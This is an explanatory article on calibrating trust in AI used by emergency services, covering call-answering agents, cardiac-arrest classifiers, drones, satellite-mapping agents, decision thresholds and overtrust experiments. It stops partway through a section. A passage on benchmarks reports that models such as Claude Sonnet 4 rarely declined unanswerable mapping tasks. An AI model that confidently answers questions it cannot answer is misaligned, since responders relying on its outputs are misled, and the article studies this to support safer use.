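# Appropriate trust and mistrust of AI in emergency operations

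## Emergency work and the autonomous systems used in it

Emergency services are the call centres, police forces, fire brigades, ambulance services and civil protection agencies that respond when people are in immediate danger. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI). Software answers some telephone calls, screens others for signs of illness, flies drones to the scene and turns satellite images into damage maps. Some of these tools are autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out some actions without a person approving each one. Trust in such a system is appropriate when it matches how well the system performs on the task and in the conditions at hand. Trusting it too much or too little can lead a dispatcher to follow a wrong prompt or ignore a correct one.

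SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, defines an emergency as an imminent, serious situation that requires immediate action and recurs regularly enough for professionals to prepare. In a crisis, people perceive a severe threat to the basic values or functioning of a society and must act under deep uncertainty. A cardiac arrest is an emergency, while an earthquake that cuts roads and power across a region is a crisis. The difference matters for AI because most of the software used in this work learns from past cases, and there are few past crises to learn from.

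### From the call to the hospital

*Star of Life*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, divides an emergency medical response into six stages: detection, reporting, response, on-scene care, care in transit and transfer to definitive care. Suppose a gas explosion brings down part of an apartment block in an American city. A neighbour finds a man lying motionless in the street and dials 911. At this point a member of the public makes all the decisions, including whether to call and what to mention.

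The call-taker decides next. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes how dispatchers assess the patient from the caller's account, set the priority, allocate ambulances and give the caller instructions to follow until help comes. According to NHTSA's *EMS, Highway Safety & Post-Crash Care*, structured protocols guide the questions and the level of urgency. Ramos, a Californian police chief, writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that this model, with a human at each step, has hardly changed since the 1980s.

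Police officers or firefighters may reach the scene before the ambulance. Paramedics then make the clinical decisions, usually within guidelines that a medical director has set in advance, according to the textbook chapter *The Basic Components of Prehospital Medicine*.

When several agencies respond to an explosion, someone has to direct them. American responders use the Incident Command System, which FEMA, the federal emergency management agency, describes as a standardized way to manage any kind of incident on scene. An incident commander sets the objectives and can have sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance. FEMA's *NIMS Basic* (2006) advises staffing only the sections the task requires, and the next level up does the work of any unstaffed section. A small fire may have a commander and one crew, while a collapsed building may have all four sections.

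The commander's decisions go into an incident action plan, which covers a fixed period and states objectives, activities, assignments and resources. The plan may be oral for a small incident, but FEMA requires a written one when the incident involves hazardous materials. The management principles FEMA teaches include unity of command, where each person reports to one supervisor, and unified command, where the leaders of several agencies set objectives together. Away from the scene, an emergency operations centre finds further resources, and a policy group allocates them when they are scarce.

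The injured man still needs a hospital, and NHTSA's *Uniform Guidelines for State Highway Safety Programs* call for the closest appropriate facility, chosen without regard to non-medical considerations. NHTSA notes that hospital staff often plan treatment from the ambulance crew's data before the patient arrives. The hospital staff take over the decisions at handover.

### Software on the telephone line

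The most autonomous systems handle the least urgent calls. In March 2026 the San Diego County Sheriff's Office put a call-answering agent named Hyper on its non-emergency line, which receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day. According to Police1, a police trade news site, the people who answer that line also answer 911, so each routine call Hyper handles leaves an operator free for 911 calls.

Hyper processes the caller's speech and asks follow-up questions. It then answers the caller, sends information by text message or transfers the call to another department, another agency or the 911 operators' queue. No person approves each step. People answer every 911 call, and any call that Hyper cannot place goes to a human operator. Callers can also ask for a person, but they then have to wait in the queue (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*).

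The office spent six months on testing and training. The vendor's software had access to tens of thousands of recordings from the line, and staff tried to confuse it and sent the errors back for correction. Hyper then answered live calls for five minutes at a time, then ten, then a few hours, with staff ready to step in. The office left it on around the clock only after it had handled the twelve busiest hours of the day.

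A week after the launch, almost 20% of calls to the line no longer reached a 911 dispatcher. On one Tuesday, callers who did reach a dispatcher had waited an average of 128 seconds, compared with 211 on the same day a year earlier. The figures come from the office itself, and the wait times cover only those two days. They do not show how often Hyper sends a caller to the wrong place. Police1 also reports that some dispatchers thought they needed the system's permission to send a deputy. Captain Nathan Rowley, who runs the communications centre, conceded that the office should have explained Hyper better to its own staff.

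Sparks, Nevada, had a similar problem. Its police department received 160,000 calls in 2025, 71% of them non-emergencies. An agent built on a product called Desk Officer now answers every call to the non-emergency number and transfers anything that may be life-threatening to a 911 dispatcher. Dispatchers helped write the transfer rules, and the department tested them for four months. In its first two weeks, the agent handled about 1,500 calls, a quarter of the non-emergency total. These calls took 50 hours, or about two minutes each. Police1 reports that the department will keep checking whether calls end up in the right place, which is sensible given the call-answering errors in Craighead County, Arkansas.

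AI has a narrower role on Seattle's emergency line. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, has processed all 911 medical calls there since December 2023. When a call appears suitable for a nurse-staffed advice line, the software shows the dispatcher a pop-up. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that dispatchers make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. The system only does two things without approval, which are monitoring the call and interrupting the dispatcher.

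Dispatchers miss up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital during the first call, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. Researchers built and tested a classifier with the emergency dispatch centre in Copenhagen to detect cardiac arrest during calls. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* explains that one neural network transcribes the call and a second program predicts from the text whether the patient's heart has stopped.

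Whether such software helps is much less certain, and Seattle is using it routinely before published studies have shown that it does. Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in medical call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven developed a model on past records, but none of those eleven tested it on independent data from elsewhere. Only two were randomised trials, and they showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian model for detecting strokes whose evaluation is also still retrospective and exploratory.

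Until an ambulance arrives, a bystander may be the only person who can help the patient. ChatCPR is an AI system that could coach bystanders by generating instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Researchers compared its instructions with those dispatchers gave in 12 real 911 calls. UC San Diego titled its announcement *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, but the researchers present the work as a proof of concept and a first step towards evaluation. Recorded calls cannot show how a frightened person would respond to the system. In a real emergency, it would tell a layperson how to treat a dying patient, with no professional in between.

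### Drones, robots and maps

A police drone might reach the collapsed building before anyone else. MITRE's *Drone as First Responder Programs* (2023) defines a "drone as first responder" programme as one in which a department stations drones around its area to launch when a call comes in. The drone captures images, some of them infrared, and streams live video to the officers on their way. *Drone Debrief*, published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes drones that leave a rooftop box and follow a pre-programmed route while a licensed pilot supervises from a desk. In the same publication, the founder of the programme in Pearland, Texas, claims that drones arrive three to six minutes before officers and that the department clears about a quarter of calls with a drone alone.

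This is routine work in some cities, and it is spreading. By February 2026, more than 1,000 US public safety agencies had the waivers needed to start, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group critical of the programmes. Not every agency with a waiver flies yet. EFF also describes a shift from hand-flown aircraft to automated flight in which one operator handles several drones. The vendor Motorola Solutions advertises automatic obstacle avoidance and automatic launch as soon as a high-priority call enters the dispatch system. With those settings, the drone takes off and steers without human approval, but people still interpret the images.

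Drones can also carry a defibrillator to a bystander, who then gets spoken guidance from the device, the drone or a dispatcher. Görgens (2025), in *Which Technologies Should Be Used to Improve Prehospital Emergency Services?*, sees promise in this for rural areas but thinks the benefits of drones in ambulance work have not been shown to justify their cost. She also imagines a more autonomous drone that reaches three equally injured people and must choose whom to help first, a choice that no service is known to leave to a machine.

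Ground robots can enter smoke or rubble where a firefighter would be at risk. They send back images and sensor readings, and some carry equipment or perform simple tasks. A robot's design determines how much it may do without approval. An operator may steer it the whole way, or set a destination and let it choose the path. Duca, Russo and Sangermano (2024), in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems in Public Realm*, note that the benefits shrink in realistic disaster trials because the machines adapt poorly to the site and are hard to use.

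In a flood or an earthquake, the operations centre needs a picture of the whole region. Image-analysis software turns satellite pictures into maps of water or damage. SAPEA classes this as an established use of AI, and agentic AI, meaning systems that can make decisions autonomously, as experimental. A mapping agent might select the images, run the analysis and recommend where to send crews without a person directing each step. Even a correct flood map does not show how many people are trapped without safe drinking water.

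AI may one day help ambulance crews choose a hospital. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Emergency Care* describes models that Hayashi and colleagues trained on symptoms and vital signs to identify strokes caused by a blocked large vessel, which need treatment at a specialist centre. In the test group, the best reported probability of a model ranking a random patient with this type of stroke above a random patient without it was 0.898. That result comes from research data, and the crew would still choose the destination.

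### Who has to trust, and why it is hard

Each person responding to the explosion depends on these systems differently. The call-taker sees the prompt and can question the caller further. A firefighter who enters the building based on drone footage has less chance to check it and more to lose. The commander may see only a map or a summary that someone in planning passes on. The agency that chose the product should know how well it works, but Seattle's fire department had no figures to share on whether its classifier improves outcomes for callers.

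The person being rescued has the least choice. Ryan Calo, a law professor whom Beekman interviewed, observed that people call 911 because they have to. Duca and colleagues note that when a machine reaches a victim first, the victim may miss the comfort of a human rescuer or may be relieved that any help has come. The wider public also has an interest, because drones film gardens and windows on the way to other people's emergencies.

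A dispatcher taking a call about a possible cardiac arrest has only seconds and the caller's words to go on, whereas an office worker who doubts a chatbot's summary can read the original later. The software may lack information too. Duca and colleagues point out that an automated estimate of who is in a building could leave out irregular migrants who appear in no official database.

Mistakes in emergency work can be fatal. In 2022 Pamela Hogan, a Seattle retiree, called 911, was transferred to the nurse line and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She died in her apartment without receiving care. The AI prompts played no part, since they began in 2023, but they now steer other callers towards the same line.

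Rare events make a system's record hard to judge. Suppose one call in 100 is a cardiac arrest, and a classifier flags 85% of the arrests and 3% of other calls. In 10,000 calls it raises 85 correct alarms and 297 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four is correct. A dispatcher who hears mostly false alarms may well start ignoring them, even though the classifier catches most of the arrests. The dispatcher also handles too few arrests to judge the classifier's accuracy from experience.

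The conditions may be new as well. SAPEA warns that a flood-forecasting system that works in one river basin can fail in another, and that AI is not yet well suited to situations that are new or lack suitable training data. Recordings from ordinary weeks on a non-emergency line probably contain little that resembles the hour after an earthquake, so past performance is the weakest guide on the worst days, when staff most need help.

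### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system under risk, expecting it to do its task. Reliance is acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it, whatever the person believes. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the system and the organisation behind it that justify depending on them. Some writers define these terms differently. Duca and colleagues, for instance, cite a view of trust that includes compliance with a robot's recommendations, which makes it hard to describe someone who complies despite having doubts.

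Seattle's experience shows why it is useful to separate reliance on prompts from trust in them and from whether they are correct. The fire department's medical director credited the prompts with a rise in calls sent to the nurse line, which the department later put at 32%. If he is right, dispatchers relied on the prompts, but they may have done so because they believed them or because they were busy and agreeing was quicker. The rise is therefore weak evidence of trust and no evidence that the prompts were correct.

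Five properties of a system and its organisation are meant to help people trust it to the right degree. Transparency means making the system's state, abilities, limits and uncertainty available to those who need them. Explainability is the system's ability to give a person reasons they can understand for a particular output or action. Researchers in robot planning use explicability to mean how closely a machine's behaviour matches what an observer expects, while writers on AI ethics use it for a principle that combines intelligibility with accountability. Accountability means that someone must explain and justify conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Repairability is how easily people can notice, stop and correct errors, and keep them from recurring, during and after an operation.

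## What appropriate trust is and when mistrust is warranted

Research on appropriate trust began with machines much simpler than the AI that now answers emergency calls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed how people depend on autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent (a machine or a person) will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Other researchers define it as a willingness to depend on the agent, but under both definitions trust matters only when the person has something to lose.

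In this account, what a person sees and hears of a system shapes their beliefs about it. Those beliefs lead to an attitude, the attitude to an intention, and the intention to action if circumstances allow. A dispatcher who trusts a prompt may still not act on it because another caller is waiting.

Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on automation for something it cannot do, and disuse when they reject automation that works. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

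### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. If a fifth of a system's cardiac arrest prompts are correct, a dispatcher who expects most of them to be correct over-trusts them, and one who expects almost none to be correct under-trusts them.

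Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of a system's capability. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of cardiac arrests when the caller speaks the local language and 50% when an interpreter is on the line. If a quarter of the arrests are reported through an interpreter, it catches 80% overall. A dispatcher who expects 80% on every call is right on average, but trusts the classifier slightly too little on most calls and far too much on interpreted ones.

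Specificity is how closely trust is tied to one part of a system (functional specificity) or to one moment (temporal specificity). A drone pilot with functionally specific trust may rely on the aircraft to avoid obstacles but still study the infrared images before deciding that a room is empty. Temporally specific trust changes with the conditions, so the same pilot would stop relying on obstacle avoidance when smoke covers the sensors.

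A person's general readiness to trust machines is a poor guide to whether they will trust a particular system appropriately. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. This is only one experiment, and the result held for automation of constant reliability, but it suggests that a service should be wary of screening out trusting staff to prevent over-trust.

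Lee and See group the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built and whether it is being used as intended). Trust that rests on several of these grounds tends to be steadier. A call-taker who trusts a classifier only because it has performed well has no other ground for trust when it makes a few errors.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus among researchers on what appropriate trust means, and frequent confusion between appropriate trust and appropriate reliance. It describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Trust and reliance therefore need separate measures, because a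 service that tested only what its dispatchers believed about a system would count such information as a success even if it hardly affected their reliance.

### Four combinations of trust and trustworthiness

A person may or may not trust a system, and the system may or may not be trustworthy for the task. The table gives a hypothetical emergency example of each combination.

| | The system is trustworthy for the task | The system is not trustworthy for the task |
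|---|---|---|
| **The person trusts it** | Appropriate trust: a planning officer uses a flood map from software that engineers have checked against past floods on the same river. | Over-trust: a commander sends crews down a road that the map shows as dry, although cloud hid the road in the satellite image. |
| **The person does not trust it** | Under-trust: a call-taker closes every cardiac arrest prompt unread, although enough of them are correct to justify another question to the caller. | Warranted mistrust: a call-taker disregards a stroke classifier that nobody has tested on interpreted calls and questions the caller as usual. |

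A good outcome does not show that someone's trust was appropriate. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, an article on medical ethics, divides each of these combinations again by whether the person has good or bad reasons. A patient who trusts an accurate system merely because it is convenient gets good advice, but would trust a dangerous system just as readily if it were equally convenient. The same applies to a dispatcher who accepts prompts because accepting takes one click.

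People can also reject a good system for bad reasons. If a well-tested system makes one recommendation that contradicts medical guidelines, a doctor is right to refuse that recommendation but wrong to discard the system over it. The article also describes the reverse error of trusting an unreliable system with everything because one of its answers agreed with the guidelines.

Few responders can examine a classifier themselves, so their reasons to trust it often have to come from someone else. The article accepts a regulator's approval as a good reason for a patient who cannot assess a system, provided suitable trials support the approval. A firefighter might rely on the brigade's own tests in the same way. An order alone is a weaker reason. One of the ten people working in British defence and security who were interviewed for *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024)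 said, "I trust something because I'm told to."

In the interviews, people in junior posts tended to speak of complete, unquestioned trust. Pilots tended to trust a system only while they kept control of it, and technical and intelligence staff were more likely to keep re-evaluating it as they worked. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common each attitude is. A fire brigade with a similar chain of command should still expect a commander's over-trust to spread to the crews, who may have no reasons of their own to doubt the system.

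### Mistrust, distrust and low trust

Authors use "distrust" and "mistrust" in conflicting ways. Lee and See use "distrust" for any trust that falls short of a system's capability, which makes distrust an error by definition. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard use "mistrust" for misjudged over-reliance, so in their terms the commander who follows the faulty flood map mistrusts it. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, treat the two words as synonyms and recommend a healthy amount of distrust. A warning that mistrust leads to deaths could therefore refer to relying on a system too much or too little.

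Over-trust and under-trust are clearer names for the mismatches. Mistrust can then mean doubt that leads a person to check a system's output, limit their reliance on it or refuse to rely on it, while distrust means a settled expectation that the system will fail or do harm. Either can be justified or unjustified. Mistrust is warranted when a system is unreliable for the task, and also when nobody has yet shown that it is reliable. For example, researchers have so far tested the Norwegian stroke model only on past calls, so a dispatcher would be right to check its output even if later trials prove it accurate.

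Researchers disagree about whether distrust is just very low trust. On the one-dimensional view, trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. On the two-dimensional view, which Peters and Visser favour, they vary independently. Low trust is then a lack of confidence that the system will help, while high distrust is active vigilance against harm. An ambulance controller who uses travel-time estimates all day but watches them closely when it snows can have high levels of both trust and distrust.

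Peters and Visser separate trust from mistrust because lowering people's trust makes them rely less on a system in every case, including when it is right. For example, a dispatcher who responded to a run of false alarms by ignoring half of all alerts at random would waste less time, but would also miss about half of the correct alerts. Being able to notice reasons to doubt a particular alert would help, but lowering trust does not provide that ability.

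The best evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions comes from the most widely used trust questionnaire in this field. It has seven statements expressing trust and five expressing distrust, and its designers combined them into one score because answers to the two sets were strongly negatively correlated. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then complete the questionnaire. A single scale fitted the answers poorly, while separate scales for trust and distrust fitted them acceptably. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of such measurements, also cites studies of online banking and shopping in which trust and distrust coexisted.

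This evidence is suggestive but limited. The trust statements are positive and the distrust statements negative, and people may answer negative statements differently whatever the topic, which could explain part of the split. The participants also watched the AI from a safe distance and did not depend on it. Peters and Visser concede that much of the work treating trust and distrust as two dimensions repeats common-sense assumptions instead of testing them. An emergency service does not need to settle the theoretical question, but it should ask staff about trust and distrust separately, because a single score could not distinguish a dispatcher who trusts the prompts and checks them from one who has no strong view of them.

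### When to act on an alert

How far a dispatcher should rely on an alert depends partly on what acting on it would involve. Let p be the probability that the alert is correct. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true alert and C the cost of acting on a false one, each compared with ignoring the alert. On average, acting brings a benefit of pB and a cost of (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C.

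Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C/(B + C).

The hypothetical classifier that raised 85 true and 297 false alerts in 10,000 calls illustrates the rule. It flags 85% of cardiac arrests (its sensitivity) and leaves 97% of other calls unflagged (its specificity). Of its 382 alerts, 85 are true, so p is about 22%.

Suppose acting on an alert means asking the caller one more question about the patient's breathing. If the alert is false, the question delays the call by a few seconds, but if it is true, the answer may reveal a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher would have missed. If the benefit of acting on a true alert (B) is 20 times the harm of acting on a false one (C), the threshold for asking is a 1/21 chance, or just under 5%, that the alert is true. The dispatcher should therefore ask the question after every alert, even though nearly four in five are false.

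Now suppose acting means diverting the only available ambulance from another patient. B and C may then be about equal, which puts the threshold at 50%, and a dispatcher who diverts the ambulance based on the alert alone makes a mistake. With these figures, there are about three and a half false alerts for each true one, so any action based on the alert alone is worthwhile only if B is more than about three and a half times C.

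An alert that is too weak to justify diverting an ambulance can still justify asking the caller a question, and the answer may then justify the diversion. Suppose the caller describes abnormal breathing, and this answer is four times as likely in a flagged call with an arrest as in one without. The odds of an arrest rise from 85:297 to 340:297, a probability of about 53%, which is just high enough to make diverting the ambulance worthwhile.

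Dispatchers who move to a telephone line where cardiac arrests are rarer would need to trust the same classifier's alerts less. If one in every 1,000 calls to a non-emergency line is about a cardiac arrest, the classifier would give 85 true alerts and 2,997 false ones in 100,000 calls. Fewer than 3% of the alerts would be correct, which is below even the 5% threshold for asking another question.

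The threshold also depends on B and C, whose values people have to choose. A service that thought B was 100 times C would have a threshold of about 1%, so it would ask the extra question on the non-emergency line too. B is smaller if the dispatcher would have recognised the arrest unaided a few seconds later, and C is larger when more callers are waiting. A dispatcher cannot work this out during a call, so the service has to decide in advance which actions an alert justifies.

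The rule works less well when nobody can list the options or their consequences. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) distinguish small-world problems, in which people can specify the possible states and outcomes, from large-world problems, in which some of these are unknown or unknowable. They argue that trust calibration and decision rules with known values suit only small-world problems. To calibrate trust, someone must be able to tell whether the system was correct.

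A flagged medical call is fairly close to a small-world problem, because similar calls recur and hospital records can later show who had a cardiac arrest. A commander after an earthquake may not know how many people are missing or which buildings will collapse next. If an AI system recommends searching the north side of a town first, investigators may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether that was correct. Benk and Sokol point out that accepting advice is only one way to handle uncertainty. People can also follow a standing rule or proceed in small steps. The commander, for example, might send one crew to look before committing the rest.

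Benk and Sokol make a conceptual argument and report no experiment. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant. Their argument is a good reason not to put invented probabilities into the formula during a disaster, but it does not justify abandoning the formula for routine alerts, where a service can estimate p from its own records.

### Repeated runs and declining to answer

Some AI systems may give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that analyse satellite images in a crisis. It describes a reliable agent as one that gives the same correct answer every time, and continues to do so when the sensor, region, season or amount of smoke changes.

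They measure this with the probability that k independent runs of a task would all succeed. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, not the cost C. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, there are 126 ways to choose five successful runs and 252 ways to choose any five, so the estimate is 0.5. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would have about a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59).

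This measure can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. For example, a team might give agents A and B ten mapping tasks and run each task ten times. Agent A fails one of the ten runs on every task. Agent B always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth, which involves night-time images. Both are 90% accurate, but for k = 5 agent A scores 0.5 on average and agent B scores 0.9. Staff could learn not to use agent B for night-time images, but agent A might fail at any time.

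The team can calculate this score only if it knows the correct answers. During a live flood, an analyst can run an agent five times and see whether the maps agree, but five matching maps may all contain the same error. The analyst therefore has reason to keep checking the maps against conditions on the ground even when the runs agree, and to stop using the agent's answer when they disagree.

An agent can also abstain, or decline to answer. Angelidis and colleagues list physical reasons why a satellite image may not support an answer. Cloud or smoke may cover the area, a satellite may not have passed over since the disaster, or the object may be too small for the image's resolution. They argue that declining a request delays responders by minutes, while a confident wrong map can lead to deaths.

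One proposal is to score abstention, an agent's choice not to answer, by comparing risk with coverage. Coverage is the share of requests that the agent answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose an agent answers all of 100 requests and gets 20 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its risk is 20%. If it declines the 30 requests where its confidence is lowest and gets only 6 of the other 70 wrong, coverage falls to 70% and risk to about 9%. If it declined 30 at random instead, risk would stay at 20% on average. Repeating the calculation at different confidence cutoffs gives a curve that a service can use to decide how many unanswered requests it will accept for a given reduction in errors.

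Published tests rarely measure whether an AI agent gives consistent results, recognizes tasks it can't do, or has confidence that matches its accuracy. Angelidis and colleagues examined 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agents that work with satellite images or maps. Only one repeated its runs, three included unanswerable tasks, and none compared the agents' confidence with their accuracy.

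The three benchmarks with unanswerable tasks give little reason to think that more accurate agents are better at declining such tasks. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while o4-mini rejected 90%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Across the three benchmarks, the researchers found no statistically significant link between accuracy and correct abstention, but each comparison covered only 8 to 11 models and so could have missed a moderate link.

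Letting an agent review and retry its work did not make its answers more reliable. On another benchmark, two rounds of review raised the share of questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly from 40% to 64.5%. The agent answered far more questions, but the share of its answers that were correct hardly changed, from 72% to 71%, so an analyst would have had no more reason to trust any single answer. Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports only assistive roles for such agents.

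Software can also show its uncertainty and leave the decision to a person. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026) presents a method that estimates a range of ambulance travel times for each journey in Skåne, Sweden. Dispatchers could use local knowledge that the model lacks to check the journeys with the most uncertain estimates. The evaluation used past data, so it can show whether the ranges were accurate but not whether busy dispatchers would pay attention to them.

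### Trust contours in air traffic control

People who use a system every day also form their own view of where it fails. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how this happens in UK air traffic control. They observed controllers in two operations rooms and in simulated training, and recorded discussions of about an hour each with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

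One of the tools air traffic controllers use warns them when it predicts that two aircraft will come closer than the required minimum distance. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed "were never conflicts" and that the skill lay in filtering them out. Another thought a tool was right 90% of the time and had learned when to be careful from being caught out. Controllers also pass on tips to colleagues, and teams differ in how they use the same equipment.

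Procter and Rouncefield call the resulting pattern trust contours. The term likens trust to a map of high and low ground, which controllers redraw as they gain experience. By the older measures, a controller with accurate contours has trust of high resolution and specificity. They conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as its users can recognise where it is weak.

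The study shows how controllers describe and use their tools, but it did not measure how often they dismissed real warnings. Air traffic control is safe for many reasons, so its safety does not prove that the controllers' contours are accurate. Differences between teams could reflect good local knowledge or mere habit. The study also covered existing tools, and AI agents may fail in less regular ways.

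Emergency dispatchers may find it harder than air traffic controllers to learn where a classifier fails. A controller sees many warnings and can check on the radar whether two aircraft really do converge. A dispatcher handles few cardiac arrests and may never hear what the ambulance crew found. Without that information, a dispatcher's judgment of the classifier would mostly reflect how often its alerts interrupt a call, which has little to do with how often they are right. A service that wants its dispatchers to learn where the classifier fails would have to send them the outcomes of flagged calls.

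### Whether people can trust a machine at all

Some philosophers think people can rely on a machine, as they rely on a ladder, but can trust only another person. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports the argument that speaking of trust outside relations between humans is a category error and treats machines as if they were people. Critics also fear that companies will use the word "trust" to make a product look ethical.

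*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) describes trust as a moral relationship in which one person accepts being vulnerable and expects honesty, commitment and respect from the other. A classifier cannot owe a caller any of these. If a fire department tells the public to trust its AI, people may overlook the managers who chose the product and the company that built it.

Those who defend the word "trust" for AI usually mean something more modest, which doesn't require the system to have motives. The medical ethics article follows the philosopher Philip Nickel, for whom trusting a medical AI system means giving it discretion to answer a medically important question. A dispatcher who lets software set a call's priority gives it this discretion without supposing that it has good intentions. Other philosophers base justified trust in an opaque system on its testing, robustness,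 record and fit with expert knowledge.

The objection therefore only slightly weakens the case for speaking of trust as a willingness to depend on a system at some risk. Replacing the word with "reliance" would also obscure a distinction that a service needs. Reliance is a behaviour, so the term covers both the dispatcher who follows a prompt with confidence and the one who follows it in doubt, though they will react differently to the next error. The critics are right, however, that callers can place moral trust only in the people who run the service. Those people must still answer to the caller when the software fails, however well it performed in tests.

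### Mistrust that comes from past treatment

Amugongo and colleagues regard mistrust as a legitimate response to injustice in communities that have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion, even when an AI system complies with every formal ethical principle. They reject the argument that, if under-trust is an error, a service should persuade reluctant residents of these communities to accept its AI.

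Suppose a police department wants to send a drone to each emergency call in a neighbourhood it has watched heavily for years. Even if the drone flies safely and finds people reliably, residents may fear that officers will use the footage for other purposes. In Lee and See's terms, their doubt concerns purpose, so better figures on performance do not address it. The department's past conduct is relevant evidence of how it will use the footage.

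Past exclusion can also be evidence of how well a system works for the excluded group. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a patient from an ethnic minority who knows that developers trained a diagnostic system only on data from other populations. The patient is justified in distrusting its diagnosis, because it is likely to be misleading for people like them. A caller with a strong accent could have similar reason to doubt a speech-based classifier that nobody has tested on such accents, although the caller may never learn that software is analyzing the call.

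A history of bad treatment does not justify doubt about everything a service offers. Past mistreatment by a police department is good evidence of how it might use its cameras, but much weaker evidence of whether a defibrillator delivered by drone will work. A resident whose understandable mistrust of the cameras leads them to refuse the defibrillator may die. The service therefore needs to find out what people doubt before it decides how to respond. Test results for their own community are relevant evidence if they doubt a system's accuracy, but if they doubt the department's intentions, the department has to change or limit what it does.

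Amugongo and colleagues recommend long-term collaboration with communities throughout a system's development, drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are persons through their relations with others. They illustrate the approach with cases from healthcare and education but do not measure its effects on trust. An emergency service could still adopt part of it at little risk by asking residents what they object to before it starts flying drones. Residents' mistrust may be hard to see once a system is running, because people who need an ambulance will usually call one whatever they think of the software.

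## How people in emergencies trust too much or too little

Researchers have observed both over-trust and under-trust in emergency work. In a staged fire at an American university, volunteers followed a guide robot even when it had led them astray a few minutes earlier. On Copenhagen's emergency line, dispatchers who saw a program's alerts for cardiac arrest recognised barely more cases than dispatchers who did not.

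### A robot in the smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire for 26 volunteers, one at a time. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" first led each volunteer to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Nobody told them the study's real purpose. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which took half of the volunteers straight to the conference room. It led the other half into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

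While the volunteer was behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot stood outside with its sign lit up, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. A doorway marked with exit signs was also nearby, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* All 26 volunteers went where the robot pointed.

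The team then tried more obvious failures on 16 other people. In one version, the robot stopped moving before the fire began, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants overall followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. All of the first 26 followed it, so 11 of these 16 must have too.

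The samples were small. Even if only 80% of people would follow a robot after seeing it make a mistake, all 13 people in a group would follow it in about one experiment in 18 (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). The volunteers came from one university. Wagner, a member of the team, reports in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that only six people saw the robot point to the dark room. Participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism, and someone who suspects a drill risks little by following the robot.

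According to the slides, participants focused on the robot and few noticed the exit sign. People who never saw the sign could not weigh it against the robot, so they may have followed the robot more because it held their attention than because they trusted it.

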